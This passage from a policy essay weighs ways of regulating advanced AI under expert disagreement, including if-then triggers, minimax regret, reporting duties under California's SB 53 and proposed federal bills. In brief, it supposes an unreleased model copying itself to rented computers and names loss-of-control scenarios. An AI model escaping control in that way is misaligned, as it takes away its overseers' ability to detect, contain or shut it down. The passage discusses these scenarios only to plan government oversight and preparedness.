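Documentation also changes what companies have an incentive to know. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers in their products, because opposing lawyers could use the documents in court. If every developer has to document its risks, a company can no longer protect itself this way. If courts can also compare developers' documents, a careless developer will look bad next to a careful one.

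Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recommend many of the same measures, including more transparency, outside evaluations, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. They argue that simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with other industries should count as evidence, as well as observed harms. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. That example makes forecasts about AI look a bit more reliable than they are, because the prediction about nuclear weapons rests on well-tested physics and there is no comparable theory of how AI systems escape control.

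People on both sides of the argument about "evidence-based AI policy" support reporting duties and outside testing. They disagree mainly about whether governments should restrict developers while the evidence is still coming in.

Critics of process regulation object that it burdens developers and could lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer the first objection by noting that leading developers have already promised to do much of what it requires voluntarily. This is convincing for registering a model, which is mostly paperwork, but less convincing for a thorough outside assessment, which takes scarce experts and may delay a release. They answer the second objection convincingly, arguing that if the evidence does lead to stricter rules, it will be because it persuaded lawmakers.

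A more serious problem is that a government can collect evidence instead of deciding. In the example, the answer about B is worth 1.6 only because the government will act if the probability turns out to be 26%. The answer would be worth nothing if the government did nothing in either case.

### Agreeing on triggers in advance

One way to connect evidence with action is to decide beforehand which findings will lead to which measures. Several AI developers have made such "if-then commitments". Anthropic, for example, had committed to stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. In May 2025, it added these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them, according to Bommasani and colleagues. As this case shows, a commitment can cover insufficient evidence by specifying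 what happens when a test gives no clear answer.

Triggers are particularly useful for disputes like C. The measure breaks even at 3.3%, so the experts who say 1% think it isn't worth taking. They would change their minds after any test result they consider at least 3.4 times as likely if the harm is coming as if it isn't, because that would raise their estimate above 3.3%. The experts who say 25% would need much stronger evidence to drop the measure, such as a reassuring result they consider about ten times as likely if the harm isn't coming as if it is.

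The two camps could agree on such results before anyone runs the test, when neither knows which side the result will favour. They would have to agree on how informative the test is, which may be difficult. The participants in the adversarial collaboration of 2023 searched for such questions and found few that would have changed the sceptics' views very much.

Triggers also have practical problems, several of which Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. Developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. Disputes about where a threshold lies, or whether someone has crossed it, can block joint action, as they have in climate negotiations. Companies under commercial pressure may abandon a voluntary limit when a rival doesn't have one.

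A government can reduce these problems by specifying who decides whether the trigger has been met and what happens if they can't tell. It also has to be able to carry out the response. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented computers, and ask who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, and whether anyone would have the legal power to shut it down. A government can answer those questions without knowing how likely the event is.

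### Choosing measures that don't depend on who is right

Decision-making under deep uncertainty is the study of how to choose when experts disagree on the probabilities. Researchers in the field look for options that do reasonably well whichever experts turn out to be right.

One of these methods is minimax regret, which picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between a policy's result and the best possible result. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the method to climate policy, using 100 model structures from published research. There is no strong consensus on how likely each part of these models is to be correct.

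For C, taking the measure causes a regret of 0.7 if the true probability is 1%, while not taking it causes a regret of 6.5 if the true probability is 25%. Under this method, the government should therefore take the measure, and it doesn't have to choose a pooling rule.

But the method gets this result by ignoring how many experts hold each view, so it would give the same answer if only one expert in 100 said 25%. It can also give strange results when the government can afford only one measure. If the choice is between A and C, the largest regret is 4.0 for A and 3.2 for C, so the method picks C. Adding B to the list raises the largest regret for C to 5.5, and the method then picks A, even though the government isn't going to take B.

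Mengesha and colleagues use a method with less arithmetic. They start with four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each, they collect scenarios that differ as much as possible, for example in whether anyone intended the harm. They judge whether each government capability would apply in each scenario, how effective it would be and what side effects it would have. Capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire are "no-regret" choices.

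In one pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions and the ability to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. If that result held up, a government could start building these abilities before settling how likely each crisis is or how much risk to accept. The result is only illustrative, because the researchers did the ratings themselves and covered just 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice.

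The method also doesn't avoid probabilities entirely, because counting every scenario equally has much the same effect as treating them as equally likely. The choice of scenarios therefore affects the ranking. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this risk and give an example from the United States, where 12 of 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism and the resulting list of capabilities was skewed towards it.

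A simpler approach to C is to look for measures with side benefits. Suppose the measure would also prevent 1 unit of ordinary, well-documented harm. Its net benefit would then be 0.3 for the experts who say 1% and 7.5 for those who say 25%, so both groups should accept it. Faster software patching may be one such measure, because it protects against human hackers even if AI-enabled attacks prove less serious than some experts fear.

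### Would speculative harms swamp every ranking?

Multiplying probability by loss can put the most extreme claim first, however little evidence there is for it, because people can always imagine a larger loss. Suppose someone claims a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion units. A measure that costs 5 and prevents 1% of the loss would have a net value of 5, which is more than the measures against A, B or C. If that weren't enough to rank first, the person could claim a loss of a trillion. Minimax regret makes this problem worse, because it ignores how improbable the harm is.

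One response is to leave out risks below a minimum probability. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes risks judged less likely than once in 100,000 years and emerging risks more than two years away. They criticise these rules for leaving out the kind of novel, uncertain risk that advanced AI poses.

The probability limit by itself might not exclude AI catastrophes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's population by the end of 2030. That is about 0.06% a year, roughly 60 times the British limit. The swamping objection concerns absurdly small probabilities, and many experts don't think the probability of an AI catastrophe is that small.

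However, these estimates are very fragile. When researchers asked members of the public about extinction, the median answer changed by a factor of 750,000 depending on the format of the question. If AI experts' estimates were even a hundredth as sensitive, a ranking based on them would mostly reflect the survey's wording.

A better response is to ask for evidence about the share of the loss a measure would prevent, as well as the probability of the loss. For the most speculative harms, there is often no good reason to think that a measure would prevent 1% of the loss rather than a millionth of it. A restriction might even increase the risk by pushing development to a country with weaker safeguards. If a measure is equally likely to raise or lower the risk by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however large the loss. Extreme harms can still be ranked under this approach, but whoever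 proposes a measure has to explain how it would work.

A government can also set aside a separate budget for extreme harms, much as people buy fire insurance without comparing it to their other spending. Measures against those harms would then compete only with each other, so a single enormous estimate couldn't determine the whole ranking. The government would still have to decide how large the budget should be. Mengesha and colleagues include a rule of this kind, "existential-tail insurance". In their pilot, the capabilities needed only in the very worst scenarios were all ways to contain AI systems, such as cutting off their computing power.

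### Disagreements that evidence can't settle

*AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) notes that disputes about values can remain even when people understand AI's effects well. The formula hides these disputes because it treats the size of the loss as a fact.

Suppose experts agree that there is a 90% chance employers will use AI to monitor their staff more closely, and that a proposed rule would prevent half of that monitoring. Suppose also that the rule's drawbacks amount to 2 units. Someone who puts the loss of privacy at 10 units would value the rule at 2.5 (0.9 × 0.5 × 10 − 2). Someone who cares less about privacy at work and puts the loss at 4 would value it at −0.2. The experts' consensus on the facts therefore doesn't settle whether the government should adopt the rule.

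An expert on AI has no special authority to say how much privacy is worth. A panel can help by showing how the ranking of priorities changes under different values, as it might also do for different pooling rules. People whom voters can remove from office should choose which values to apply.

### A state law that requires reports

Newsom's veto led fairly directly to a law that produces evidence. He asked for the report that became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and on 29 September 2025 SB 53 became law. According to the legislature's digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), large developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework describing how they manage risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of these models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, and the law protects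 employees who warn of serious dangers.

SB 53 is close to pure process regulation. Developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't prescribe particular standards, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). California's government therefore didn't need a consensus on how likely such events are.

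In the example, SB 53 is a way to study B, but it will probably provide only part of the answer. Much of the evidence will come from the developers. An earlier draft required annual independent audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't. Incident reports can also be brief. The text published by Counsel Stack requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outside researchers can't demand to see them.

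A developer also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, as in Anthropic's case from January 2026. A duty to search for incidents would have produced more evidence there than a duty to report them.

SB 53's other weakness is that the evidence it gathers doesn't trigger any new requirements. If the reports showed that the probability of a catastrophe was 26% instead of 2%, developers would not have to do anything differently unless the legislature passed another law. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also criticises the law as hard to update. ARI preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that the state's legislature passed, because it barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

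In September 2026, ARI and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, arguing that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards (ARI, 2026). They also wrote that it "should now be clear" that the most advanced systems pose substantial catastrophic risks. The incidents of that summer don't establish this, since they support only one step in the argument for loss of control. But the case for mandatory outside audits doesn't depend on that claim, because audits are a way to find out how large the risk is if its size is unknown.

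### Federal bills that add the power to act

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on advanced AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who would test the models | What the government could do |
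|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |

These bills would fix the main weakness of SB 53 by letting someone act on the evidence. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the approach that suits B, which is to find the answer, then act if it is bad. Government evaluators would not have to rely on what developers chose to report. The power to limit how fast capabilities grow resembles the adaptive limits in *Technology Speed Limits*, which a regulator can tighten or relax as it learns.

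A regulator can have the power to block a model without having a trigger, which is a rule set in advance for which result leads to which response. Such a regulator can always ask for one more study. If it published the results that would lead it to block a release, developers could plan for them, and the public could see whether it followed its own rule.

Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is time. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous development almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. In that time, at the rates the United Nations panel cites, the software tasks that AI can complete would become 6 to 23 times as long. If the delay halved the share of the harm the government could prevent, the value of learning the answer about B would fall from 1.6 to 0.3.

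Some of the evidence could arrive sooner. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. That is three years before audits would have begun under the early draft of SB 53.
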